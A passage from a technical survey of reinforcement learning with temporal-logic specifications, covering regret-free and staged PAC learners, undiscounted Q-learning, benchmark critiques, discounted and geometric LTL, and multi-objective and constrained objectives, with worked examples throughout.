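PAC guarantees concern the policy at the end of learning. Regret measures the loss along the way. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^* - \mathrm{PSat}(\pi_k)\big).$$

An algorithm is regret-free if $R(K)/K$ approaches 0. Rupak Majumdar, Mahmoud Salamati and Sadegh Soudjani published such an algorithm for LTL specifications in 2025.

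Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may use suboptimal policies infinitely often. In Environment A, for instance, a learner could choose "risky" in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and "steady" in all others. Each choice of "risky" adds 0.4 to its regret. After 10,000 episodes, it has chosen "risky" 100 times, so its regret is 40 and its average loss per episode is 0.004. The average approaches 0 even though the learner never stops choosing "risky". Conversely, if the values of the policies converge to the optimum, the average loss also approaches 0.

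They conclude that a regret-free guarantee is significantly weaker than convergence in the limit. This is true asymptotically, but a regret bound known in advance also limits the loss after finitely many episodes, which convergence in the limit does not. Such a bound gives a PAC guarantee, because a policy picked at random from the first $K$ has expected loss at most $R(K)/K$. By the impossibility theorem, a regret bound for a non-finitary formula must therefore depend on some property of the environment, such as $p_{\min}$.

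### Guessing the unknown parameter

A learner that knows no such property can guess one and keep improving the guess. Palasamudram and colleagues do this in stages for a known target set. In stage $k$, the guess for $p_{\min}$, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability are all the same number:

$$p_k = \varepsilon_k = \delta_k = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

The learner simulates $N_k$ episodes and adds the observed transitions to its counts from earlier stages. Assuming that $p_k$ is a valid lower bound, it merges the end components it can identify with enough confidence. It computes the lower and upper bounds on the values from scratch, so errors from earlier stages do not persist. It then returns a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal for the learned model.

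Once $1/2^k \le p_{\min}$, the guess is valid, and $\pi_k$ is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta_k$, provided $N_k$ is large enough. The rest of the proof uses the same two facts as Le and colleagues' proof. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than the gap between the optimal value and the next-best value, any policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum must be optimal. Since the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

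In Environment B with $e = 0.001$, the guess becomes valid in stage 10. The gap is 0.5, so the tolerance is already small enough in stage 2. The probability that any stage from the tenth onwards fails is at most

$$\sum_{k=10}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^k} = \frac{1}{512}.$$

Palasamudram and colleagues write that the decisive stage depends only on the gap, but as the example shows, it also depends on $p_{\min}$.

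They also derive a lower bound on the gap. Let $D$ be the largest common denominator that any state-action pair needs for its transition probabilities. Then the gap is at least

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|}.$$

For Environment B, which has four states, two actions and $D = 1{,}000$, the bound is about $6 \cdot 10^{-56}$, although the true gap is 0.5. A learner relying on the bound would have to wait until stage 184.

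For omega-regular objectives, the staged approach could handle the missing target set by recomputing it in each stage. Once the guess for $p_{\min}$ is valid, enough samples of every transition reveal the whole graph with high probability. Recomputing the target set would add one more source of error per stage, and its probability could shrink in the same way. Palasamudram and colleagues do not carry out this extension.

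Their experiments do not use the algorithm from the proof, because the theoretical $N_k$ is "astronomically large and cannot be used". They instead use an $N_k$ that grows quadratically with $k$, and a heuristic that ends episodes that seem stuck. The convergence proof does not cover these changes. On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality stabilised in stage 2 in the median case and in stage 7 at the latest, always within 0.01 of the optimum. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million.

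Palasamudram and colleagues see this as confirmation of the theory. In stage 2, however, the guess for $p_{\min}$ is still 1/4, so the theorem applies only if every transition in the benchmark has probability at least 1/4. The early success may have more to do with the benchmarks, since six of the nine have an optimum of 1. The learner also cannot detect that its policy is already optimal. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16.

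### Q-learning without a discount factor

Chang and Bansal remove the model. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning for reachability with no discount factor and no reward. The table entries are fixed at 1 for target states and at 0 for all other terminal states, where a run ends. All other entries start at 0 and change by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

In the earlier example, undiscounted Q-learning went wrong in a state where one action led back to the same state, because that action's inflated value could sustain itself. Such a loop is an end component. Chang and Bansal assume that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so every run ends with probability 1 under every policy.

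This assumption provides a substitute for the discount factor. Let $T_s$ be the largest expected time, over all policies, until a run from $s$ ends. One step uses up one unit of that time, so for every action $a$

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,T_{s'} \le T_s - 1,$$

where $T_{s'} = 0$ for terminal states. Now measure the error of a table by the largest value of $|Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|/T_s$, where $Q^*$ is the correct table, and call it $E$. If the learner could apply the exact Bellman equation once, the new error at $(s,a)$ would be at most

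$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,T_{s'}\,E \;\le\; (T_s-1)\,E .$$

Dividing by $T_s$ shows that the weighted error shrinks to at most $1 - 1/\max_s T_s$ times its previous value. In Environment B with $e = 0.001$, the longest expected time is 1,001 steps, so this factor is about 0.999. It has the same role in the proof as a discount factor of 0.999 in ordinary Q-learning, but the learner does not need it as an input, and it does not change the values.

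Each update uses one random successor rather than the exact average over successors. Under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, this noise averages out, and the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. Since every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by some positive margin, the policy that always picks the action with the highest entry is eventually optimal. This guarantee does not apply to the policy the agent follows while exploring.

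Chang and Bansal also prove convergence for a second version, which stores each episode and applies its updates in reverse order. An update near the target then affects the whole path at once instead of moving back one state per episode.

Quasar needs memory for $|S||A|$ values, while a model can need up to $|S|^2|A|$. The model reaches that size only if every action can lead to almost any state. According to the figures in the two papers, the nine benchmarks have about one to three transitions per state-action pair, so a model that stores only observed transitions would not be much larger than the Q-table.

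The no-end-component assumption is a severe restriction. Chang and Bansal call it a building block rather than a restriction, because merging each maximal end component into a single state turns any MDP into one that satisfies it. Merging requires the transition graph, which the learner does not have. A learner that built the graph from samples would have to store the observed transitions, losing much of the advantage of being model-free. It could also merge states wrongly if it had not yet seen a rare transition out of them. Chang and Bansal name handling arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

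### What the nine benchmarks test

Chang and Bansal tested both versions of Quasar against the staged algorithm on the same nine benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The table gives the median final error of the estimated value in the initial state.

| Benchmark | Best probability | End components merged beforehand | Quasar, reverse order | Quasar, ordinary order | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
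| ij.3 | 1 | no | $9\cdot10^{-13}$ | 0.00013 | 0.0069 |
| philosophers.3 | 1 | no | 0 | 0.000015 | 0.020 |
| rabin.3 | 1 | no | 0 | 0.000017 | 0.0072 |
| ij.10 | 1 | no | $2\cdot10^{-11}$ | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| consensus.2 | 1 | no | $6\cdot10^{-12}$ | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| firewire | 1 | no | 0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| pacman | 0.551 | yes | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.062 |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | yes | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 |
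| csma | 0.5 | yes | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.041 |

Chang and Bansal conclude that the reverse-order version converges on all nine benchmarks with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the staged algorithm. On the first six, it needed 5 to 215 samples. They explain this with a theorem about environments where every reachable terminal state is a target. The first update of an entry has step size 1, which overwrites the old value, so one successful episode sets every entry along its path to 1.

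The estimate can also jump to 1 when the true value is lower. In Environment B, this happens if the first toss of "coin" succeeds, although the correct value is 0.5. The estimate is exact on the six benchmarks only because their correct value is 1. If their terminal states are all targets, as the theorem requires, every run ends in a target, so every policy is optimal.

On zeroconf, the final error equals the true value of 0.00002, so the estimate has stayed at or very near its initial value of 0. Quasar's error was below 0.01 after one sample, but this is not evidence of convergence, because a learner that never updates its table would also have an error below 0.01.

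This leaves pacman and csma as meaningful tests of the reverse-order version. Its error was below 0.01 after about 10,000 samples on pacman and 10 million on csma. But these two and zeroconf are the only benchmarks with an optimum below 1, and they are also the three whose end components Chang and Bansal merged beforehand. So Quasar has not yet estimated a probability strictly between 0 and 1 without this preprocessing.

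The comparison with the staged algorithm is also less clear than it looks, because Chang and Bansal take the midpoint of that algorithm's guaranteed interval as its estimate of the value. If the optimum is 1 and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1, the error counts as 0.05, however good the policy is. Palasamudram and colleagues measured the policy instead in their own experiments, where the staged algorithm had found a policy with value 1 on consensus.2 after about 400,000 samples. Quasar gives no interval, so its user cannot tell how far the estimate is from the true value.

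The ordinary version failed on four benchmarks, although its convergence theorem is just as strong. On firewire, where the target is at least 76 steps away, its estimate was still 0 after 280 million samples, even though every episode had reached the target. Chang and Bansal attribute the failure to the step sizes of $1/N$ after $N$ visits, which make each entry an average that includes all the outdated zeros from earlier episodes. They estimate that the resulting delay grows exponentially with the distance to the target.

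| What the learner must know | Algorithm | Guarantee | Scope | Model-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transition graph and a limit on waiting times | Fu and Topcu | PAC | LTL | no |
| $p_{\min}$ | Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger | PAC | reachability, in principle LTL | no |
| transient time $B$ and a bound on some transition probabilities | Wagner and colleagues | PAC, with a generative model | recurrence | no |
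| $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ | Perez and colleagues | PAC | omega-regular | no |
| expected conditional distance | Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee | PAC | reachability | depends on the learner for the $H$-step problem |
| target set, but no numerical parameter | Palasamudram and colleagues | all late policies optimal | reachability; omega-regular if the learner also estimates the graph | no |
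| target set, and that no end component contains a non-terminal state | Chang and Bansal | all late greedy policies optimal | reachability | yes |

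## Altered objectives that can be learned in finite time

The guarantees in the last section require some knowledge of the environment. A user without that knowledge can instead change what the temporal operators mean, so that an agent can learn the objective from a number of samples fixed in advance. The agent may then learn a different policy from the one the original formula called for. How much this matters depends on whether that formula expressed what the user wanted, and omega-regular objectives often leave out something the user cares about.

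### Missing deadlines and vacuous satisfaction

The objective $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charger}$ requires a robot to return to its charger infinitely often but sets no deadline. A robot that returns once every million steps satisfies it with probability 1, as does one that returns every second step, so maximising satisfaction probability does not favour more frequent returns.

The user can write a deadline into the formula. For example, $\mathsf{G}(g \vee \mathsf{X}g \vee \mathsf{XX}g)$ allows at most two steps in a row without $g$. Such formulas grow with the deadline, and Yang and colleagues note that even "$a$ holds for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms. *About Time* (2025) instead adds clocks to a reward machine, which can then penalize the agent for time spent waiting. A deadline alone does not make the objective PAC-learnable, because the example is a safety formula and can be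 violated at any time.

A policy can also satisfy a formula vacuously. The response formula $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}a)$, "every request is eventually granted", holds in every run without requests. A delivery robot that can disable its call button can therefore satisfy it with probability 1 without delivering anything. If deliveries sometimes fail, disabling the button may be the only optimal policy. Adding $\mathsf{GF}r$ to the formula rules this out, but also makes the robot responsible for ensuring that requests keep arriving.

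*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes checking which clauses of a specification mattered to the learned policy, because the success rate does not show this. In its example from FrozenLake, a standard grid world, two paths are equally successful, but a clause about a reset is vacuous on only one of them.

### Geometric LTL

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) define geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires with probability $\theta$ at every step. $\mathsf{F}_\theta g$ holds if $g$ occurs before the operator expires, and $\mathsf{G}_\theta g$ holds if $g$ does not fail before then. The value of a run is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula holds. This is $(1-\theta)^n$ for $\mathsf{F}_\theta g$ if $g$ first occurs after $n$ steps, and $1-(1-\theta)^n$ for $\mathsf{G}_\theta g$ if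 $g$ first fails after $n$ steps.

To learn such an objective, the agent runs the environment together with a small random process that tracks the operators. For $\mathsf{G}_\theta g$, this process rejects at the first step without $g$. At every step with $g$, it accepts with probability $\theta$ and otherwise continues. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the process accepts. In Littman and colleagues' example, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. Combining this task with a grid of 25 cells produced an MDP with 98 states.

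### Discounted LTL

Discounted LTL, which Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced in 2014, gives each run a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, adapted it to unknown environments. Let $\lambda < 1$ be the discount factor and $\rho_i$ the part of the run $\rho$ from position $i$ on. Then

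$$[\![\mathsf{F}_\lambda\varphi,\rho]\!] = \sup_{i\ge0}\lambda^i\,[\![\varphi,\rho_i]\!], \qquad [\![\mathsf{G}_\lambda\varphi,\rho]\!] = 1-\sup_{i\ge0}\lambda^i\big(1-[\![\varphi,\rho_i]\!]\big).$$

Negation turns a value $v$ into $1-v$, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

Discounted LTL gives $\mathsf{F}g$ and $\mathsf{G}g$ the same values as geometric LTL with $\lambda = 1-\theta$. The two logics differ on combined formulas. If $\mathsf{F}g$ and $\mathsf{G}s$ each have a value of 0.5, their conjunction has a value of 0.5 in discounted LTL but 0.25 in geometric LTL, where the two operators expire independently.

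The formula $\mathsf{G}_\lambda p \wedge \mathsf{F}_\lambda\neg p$ can be partly satisfied even though it requires $p$ to hold forever and also to fail at some point. At $\lambda = 0.99$, an agent that can make $p$ false at any time does best to keep it true for 69 steps, which gives a value of about 0.5. The agent has to count these steps, so it needs more memory the closer $\lambda$ is to 1. If a formula contains several discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

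With a single discount factor, a reward machine with finite memory can produce the formula's exact value as a discounted reward. For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda g$, the machine gives zero reward until $g$ occurs and $1-\lambda$ at every step from then on. If $g$ first occurs at step $n$, the discounted total is $\lambda^n$. For "or", the machine runs the machines for both parts and tracks the difference between their totals. After $k$ steps, neither total can grow by more than $\lambda^k$, so once the difference is at least that large, the machine can drop the part that is behind. Q-learning can then be used on the product of the MDP and this machine.

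### LTL on finite traces

LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas on runs that end, so an ordinary finite automaton can check them. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) describes taking the product of this automaton with the MDP and maximising the probability of reaching an accepting state. *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives the example $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{tree} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{rock}$. Its automaton only has to track which of the two objects the agent has found, and the goal is the state in which the agent has found both.

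This reduction does not by itself make the objective PAC-learnable. In the usual definition, which *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses, traces are finite but have no maximum length. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) distinguishes two ways to apply such a formula to an infinite run, requiring either some finite prefix or every finite prefix to satisfy it. For $\mathsf{F}g$, the first reading is ordinary reachability, which is not PAC-learnable. Every formula becomes finitary only if the traces have a fixed length $H$.

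Finite traces also remove the distinction between $\mathsf{GF}g$ and $\mathsf{FG}g$. Alur and colleagues point out that both mean that $g$ holds at the last step. Some finite prefix of an infinite run therefore satisfies $\mathsf{GF}g$ exactly when the run satisfies $\mathsf{F}g$, and every finite prefix satisfies it exactly when the run satisfies $\mathsf{G}g$. *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation* lists recurrence and persistence among the tasks that LTLf can express, but LTLf cannot express them in their original sense, which applies to infinite runs.

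### One formula under each meaning

The table evaluates $\mathsf{GF}g$ on three runs, with $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\theta = 0.01$.

| Run | LTL | Discounted LTL | Geometric LTL | LTLf, 1,000 steps | LTLf, 1,005 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ at every tenth step, forever | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| $g$ for 1,000 steps, then never | 0 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 | 1 | 0 |
| no $g$ for 100 steps, then $g$ forever | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |

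Discounted and geometric LTL both give the highest value to the only run that violates the original formula. The first run's value differs between them because discounted LTL depends only on the worst wait, while in geometric LTL every wait is another chance for the inner operator to expire.

The geometric values use Yang and colleagues' 2023 formal definition. Littman and colleagues' own construction counts it as success if the outer operator expires while the inner one is still waiting for $g$, whereas the later definition still requires $g$ to occur before the inner operator expires. Under their construction, the third run has a value of 0.56 instead of 0.37. This difference supports Alur and colleagues' claim that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear.

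### Why discounting makes learning possible

In the mirrored environments, where one action leads to the goal with probability $p$ per step and the other to a dead end, always taking the wrong action is worth 0 under $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathit{goal}$ and always taking the right one is worth

$$\frac{p\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-p)} .$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ this is again only about 0.0001, so confusing the two actions makes almost no difference. A larger $p$ makes the mistake worse, but the learner also discovers it sooner. For a tolerance of 0.05, only values of $p$ above 0.00053 matter, so the discount factor takes the place of a known minimum transition probability. At $p = 0.00053$, about 4,300 samples are enough to see an informative transition with probability 90%.

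Discounting affects safety objectives the same way. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at every step, the discounted value of "always safe" is still 0.9999.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes learning slower. At $\lambda = 0.9999$, the same calculation gives about 437,000 samples instead of 4,300.

### Continuity as a general condition

Yang and colleagues generalised this idea in 2023. They treat an objective as a function $f$ that assigns a number to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs $w$ and $w'$ with the same first $H$ steps satisfy

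$$|f(w)-f(w')| \le \varepsilon .$$

An objective $f$ is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a step $H$ such that what happens after $H$ can change the value $f(w)$ of an infinite sequence $w$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is computable if a program can approximate $f(w)$ to any desired accuracy by reading only finitely much of $w$. Computability implies uniform continuity and also lets the learner calculate $H$.

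The proof turns the objective into an $H$-step problem. It assigns each history of length $H$ the value of one infinite run that begins with it, which changes the objective by at most $\varepsilon$. An existing PAC algorithm can then maximise this value as a reward at step $H$, as with finitary formulas. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the new problem is within about $2\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$ of optimal for the original, depending on how one counts the approximation error.

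The condition separates the objectives as follows:

- Discounted reward is continuous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step $H$ add up to at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a horizon of 688 steps is enough.
- Geometric LTL is continuous. Once all operators expire at the same step, the rest of the run no longer matters. If their expiry probabilities are $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m$, the probability that this has not happened within $H$ steps is $(1-\theta_1\cdots\theta_m)^H$. For $\mathsf{GF}g$ with $\theta = 0.01$ for both operators and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound gives a horizon of about 30,000 steps.
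- "Eventually goal" is not continuous. A run that never reaches the goal has the value 0, but another run can agree with it for any number of steps and then reach the goal, which gives it the value 1.

Discounted LTL also passes the test, with a horizon of $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda$ for the largest discount factor $\lambda$ in the formula. Alur and colleagues use this horizon in their PAC algorithm, which works even when an optimal policy needs infinite memory.

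These proofs establish that a sample bound exists, but they don't provide practical algorithms. In the general construction of Yang and colleagues, every history is a separate state. With three environment states, two actions and a horizon of 299 steps, there are more than $10^{232}$ histories. A reward machine avoids this by tracking only the parts of the history that affect the reward.

Continuity is sufficient for an objective to be learnable in finite time, but it is not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that gives 0 to a single sequence with ever longer gaps and 1 to every other run. It is discontinuous at that sequence but trivial to learn, because any memoryless policy in a finite environment produces the sequence with probability 0.

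### The price: a different optimal policy

Suppose a robot can take two routes to a goal. The shortcut takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. The detour takes 20 steps and always succeeds. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the shortcut has value $0.9 \cdot 0.99 \approx 0.89$ and the detour $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the robot takes the shortcut despite its avoidable 10% risk of failure. With LTLf and a limit of ten steps, it makes the same choice.

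In this example, the agent chooses the detour if $\lambda$ is above about 0.9945, and a longer detour requires a higher $\lambda$.

When the task is to reach a goal safely, the conflict arises only in stochastic environments. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a deterministic setting with discount factor $\beta$, a safe arrival after $N$ steps has discounted value $\beta^N$ and a failure has value 0. Any success is then worth more than a failure, and discounting only favours faster successes. For recurrence, the conflict can arise even in a deterministic environment, because an agent that can choose between the first two runs in the table will choose the one that violates $\mathsf{GF}g$.

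Discounting can also make vacuous satisfaction more attractive. Under $\mathsf{G}_\lambda(r \to \mathsf{F}_\lambda a)$, a run without requests has value 1. If a request comes at the first step and the robot answers it ten steps later, the value is 0.90. Both runs satisfy the ordinary LTL formula, but the discounted objective rewards the robot for preventing requests, for example by disabling its call button.

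Discounting lowered accuracy in some experiments with language models but not in others. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that discounting led agents to use fewer turns and lowered their accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. At a discount factor of 0.95, each additional turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, found that four models gave shorter answers to mathematics problems with no loss of average accuracy. But it reports only discount factors that had matched or exceeded the undiscounted accuracy in training, so the result shows that a harmless discount factor can exist but doesn't show that a user could pick one in advance.

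### The real objective or a proxy

The altered objective can be exactly what the user wants. If a robot breaks down with probability $\theta$ at every step, $\mathsf{F}_\theta\,\mathit{goal}$ measures the probability that it reaches the goal while it still works. The expiry probability then describes the robot, and taking the risky shortcut may be the right decision. A PAC guarantee for this objective is then useful to the user.

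Littman and colleagues claim more broadly that geometric LTL specifies tasks independently of the environment. In their example, one action passes through a bad state once on the way to the goal. A second action avoids that state but, with probability $p$, traps the agent in a bad state forever. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, a large enough penalty for bad states makes the agent correctly choose the second action at $p = 0.1$, but no penalty, however large, does so at $p = 0.3$. The geometric formula for "avoid bad states until the goal" gives the correct choice for every $p$ below 1, because the first action always violates it. This example favours the claim because the wrong action has no chance of success. In the example with the shortcut and the detour, the choice still depends on the expiry probability.

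Many users include a discount factor only to make learning possible. Someone who asks a robot never to enter the stairwell probably does not consider entering it after 1,000 steps nearly as good as never entering it, but at $\lambda = 0.99$ such a run has the value 0.99996. The altered objective is then a proxy for what the user wants, in the same sense that Yang and colleagues describe the reward schemes for LTL as proxies.

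A user of a proxy can move $\lambda$ closer to 1, but the number of samples needed grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches 1, and by the impossibility theorem no method can avoid this growth in every environment. The user can also test the learned policy against the original formula. For a non-finitary formula, that test requires a bound on how long a run takes to settle, such as the recurrence time. The altered objective was meant to make this kind of knowledge unnecessary.

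## Several objectives, opponents and uncertain models

The methods so far assume one specification and one environment with fixed probabilities. But a user may want several things from a robot, another agent may work against it, and the simulator may have the wrong probabilities. The product with an automaton works in all three settings. The sink translation also works for several objectives, and it works against an opponent if a second sink is added. Good-for-MDPs automata fail against an opponent, and no reward translation can correct wrong probabilities in the simulator.

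### Specifications in order of priority

With several specifications, each policy has a list of satisfaction probabilities, one per specification. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) compares these lists lexicographically. An optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the first specification. Among the policies that do so, it maximises the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. Even a small loss on a higher-ranked specification therefore outweighs any gain on lower-ranked ones.

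The priority order of the objectives can matter a great deal. In a grid example from *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), a robot moves one or two steps at a time, at random. It should keep visiting one of two pairs of fields forever, never enter a dangerous field, and eventually reach a charger. If both step lengths are equally likely and the tasks are prioritised in this order, the best probabilities are 1, 0.75 and 0.25. If safety comes first, its probability rises to 1, but that of the recurring visits falls to 0.5. If the visits come first and the other two tasks share second place, the robot heads for a different corner and achieves 1, 0.5 and 1, because the probabilities of the two tied tasks then add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

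To encode the order in a single reward, Hahn and colleagues run one good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton per specification alongside the environment. Each automaton has a bit, which changes to 1 when the automaton takes an accepting transition. Whenever at least one bit is 1, the agent can claim credit for every bit that is 1, after which all bits return to 0. Once all bits are 1, it has to claim the credit.

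Each specification has a weight, and a cash-in is worth the total weight of the bits that were 1. The value of a run is the average worth of its cash-ins, or 0 if they stop. Since this average is per cash-in, not per step, the delay between cash-ins does not lower it. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms that satisfy different specifications, with weights 3 and 1. Cashing in after every room gives an average of 2, but waiting for both bits gives 4. An extended version of the sink turns these values into rewards for ordinary Q-learning.

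The weights must make even the smallest loss on one specification outweigh everything the agent could gain on those ranked below it. Let $d$ be the smallest non-zero difference between two deterministic memoryless policies in their probability of satisfying any one specification. Hahn and colleagues set the last weight to $f_k = 1$ and require

$$f_i \ge \Big(1+\frac1d\Big) f_{i+1}.$$

With three specifications and $d = 0.1$, the weights 121, 11 and 1 are enough. A loss of 0.1 on the first specification lowers the weighted sum by 12.1, and the other two can add at most 12. With suitable weights, every optimal deterministic policy for the weighted problem is also optimal for the priority order. But $d$ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the user has to guess the weights, as with $\zeta$.

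### Weighing specifications against each other

If no specification has absolute priority, the user can choose weights that express the desired trade-off. Hahn and colleagues give an example with two coins, where the first lands heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. The two specifications are that the first coin never shows heads and that the second shows heads at least once. The agent chooses in advance how many times to flip both coins, up to four, or sets both to heads.

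| Choice | First coin never heads | Second coin heads at least once |
|---|---|---|
| no flips | 1 | 0 |
| one flip | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| two flips | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| three flips | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| four flips | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| set both to heads | 0 | 1 |

None of these choices is better than another on both counts, so all six are Pareto optimal. If the two weights add up to 1, the agent doesn't flip when the weight on the first coin is above 0.75. It flips four times when that weight is between about 0.31 and 0.62, and sets both coins to heads when the weight is below 0.31. Training with different weights therefore finds the available trade-offs. Computing all of them exactly can take more than polynomial time, even when the probabilities are known.

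The first and last rows are also optimal under the two possible priority orders. To give the first coin priority, the formula for the weights requires a weight about 16.6 times the second coin's, although a factor just above 3 is enough here.

### A specification combined with numerical reward

Some preferences are easier to express as numbers, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adds accepting transitions to a reward machine. The agent should maximise the discounted reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. In the paper's main example, a robot patrols four corner rooms connected by corridors, one of which is blocked by a loose wire. The robot can retrace its steps or try to repair the wire, which destroys the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise shortens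 every later round. A reward for each round can make the repair look worthwhile, but the robot avoids the wire if it is also required to complete infinitely many rounds.

An optimal policy may not exist for such an objective. Suppose the agent chooses $a$ or $b$ at every step, the reward is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the specification is $\mathsf{GF}b$. With a discount factor of $\lambda = 0.99$, choosing $a$ forever gives a return of 100 but violates the specification. Choosing $a$ for 1,000 steps and $b$ from then on satisfies it and gives a return of about 99.996. Switching later always increases the return, but no policy that satisfies the specification reaches 100.

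In this example, the reward depends almost entirely on the beginning of the run and the specification only on the end. The translation therefore has two phases. In the first, the agent collects the machine's rewards without discounting, and after each step it moves to the second phase with probability $1-\lambda$. It is still in the first phase after $n$ steps with probability $\lambda^n$, so its expected total equals the discounted reward. In the second phase only the sink pays, with a large reward $f$. (The paper's formal definition swaps the probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, but its figure has them the right way round.)

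If $f$ is large enough, and $\zeta$ is close enough to 1 for that $f$, the best total is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of

$$(\text{best discounted reward among specification-optimal policies}) + f\cdot(\text{best satisfaction probability}).$$

To use the learned policy, the agent follows its first phase for many steps and then switches to the second for good.

Environment A illustrates the choice of $f$. With a reward of 1 for each $g$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, "risky" has a discounted reward of 60 and "steady" about 49.7. "Risky" has a satisfaction probability of 0.6 instead of 1. The agent therefore chooses "steady" only if $0.4f$ exceeds the difference of about 10.3, so $f$ must be above 25.6. The default in Hahn and colleagues' experiments, $f = 10$, would be too small here. The reward machine of Kazemi and colleagues serves a similar purpose for average reward in communicating environments.

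### A minimum probability for a second task

A user may also want to maximise one satisfaction probability while keeping another above a threshold. Wagner and colleagues study this problem for two sets of states $F$ and $F'$:

$$\max_\pi \Pr{}^{\pi}(F \text{ infinitely often}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(F' \text{ infinitely often}) \ge q .$$

Memoryless policies are no longer enough. Suppose an agent can either wait or go, and going leads with equal probability to an absorbing target or an absorbing trap. The agent must maximise its chance of reaching the target while avoiding the trap with probability at least 0.9. The optimal policy goes with a total probability of 0.2, which gives a 0.1 chance of reaching the target. But a memoryless policy that goes with any positive probability at each step eventually goes with probability 1, so it reaches the trap with probability 0.5.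 The agent should instead randomise once at the start, between always waiting (probability 0.8) and going (probability 0.2).

Wagner and colleagues prove that, if the constraint can be met, some mixture of this kind with only two memoryless policies is optimal. These policies may themselves randomise, but two deterministic ones are enough if the agent has one extra bit of memory that records whether it last visited $F$ or $F'$.

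Their learner is model-based and samples every state-action pair $N$ times from a generative model. It finds the maximal end components in the observed graph and merges each into a single state. The agent can leave a merged state through one of the component's exits or commit to staying. Staying leads to one of four absorbing states, depending on whether the component contains states of $F$, of $F'$, of both or of neither. This leaves a constrained reachability problem, which an existing algorithm for average reward can solve. The resulting policy is nearly optimal but may miss the threshold $q$ by $\varepsilon$.

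The bound of about $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair, which an earlier section gave for a single recurrence objective, also holds with the constraint. Here $B$ is the transient time and $p$ bounds the probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components. The learner identifies these components wrongly with probability at most

$$|S|^2|A|\,e^{-Np} + |S||A|\,e^{-N/B}.$$

With 10 states, 2 actions, $p = 0.01$ and $B = 10$, 1,000 samples per state-action pair bring this below 1%. The second term covers actions that can leave a component. If all the exits of such an action were very rare, some policy would take very long to settle, so $B$ would be large.

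Unlike in constrained average reward, the learner must also identify the components, which accounts for the term $1/p$. If $p$ and $B$ are unknown, the learner can rerun the algorithm on more and more samples, assuming $B = N^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon = N^{-1/4}$. The constraint violation and the loss in the objective then approach 0 with probability 1. Wagner and colleagues leave general omega-regular objectives and additional constraints for future work.

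### An opponent

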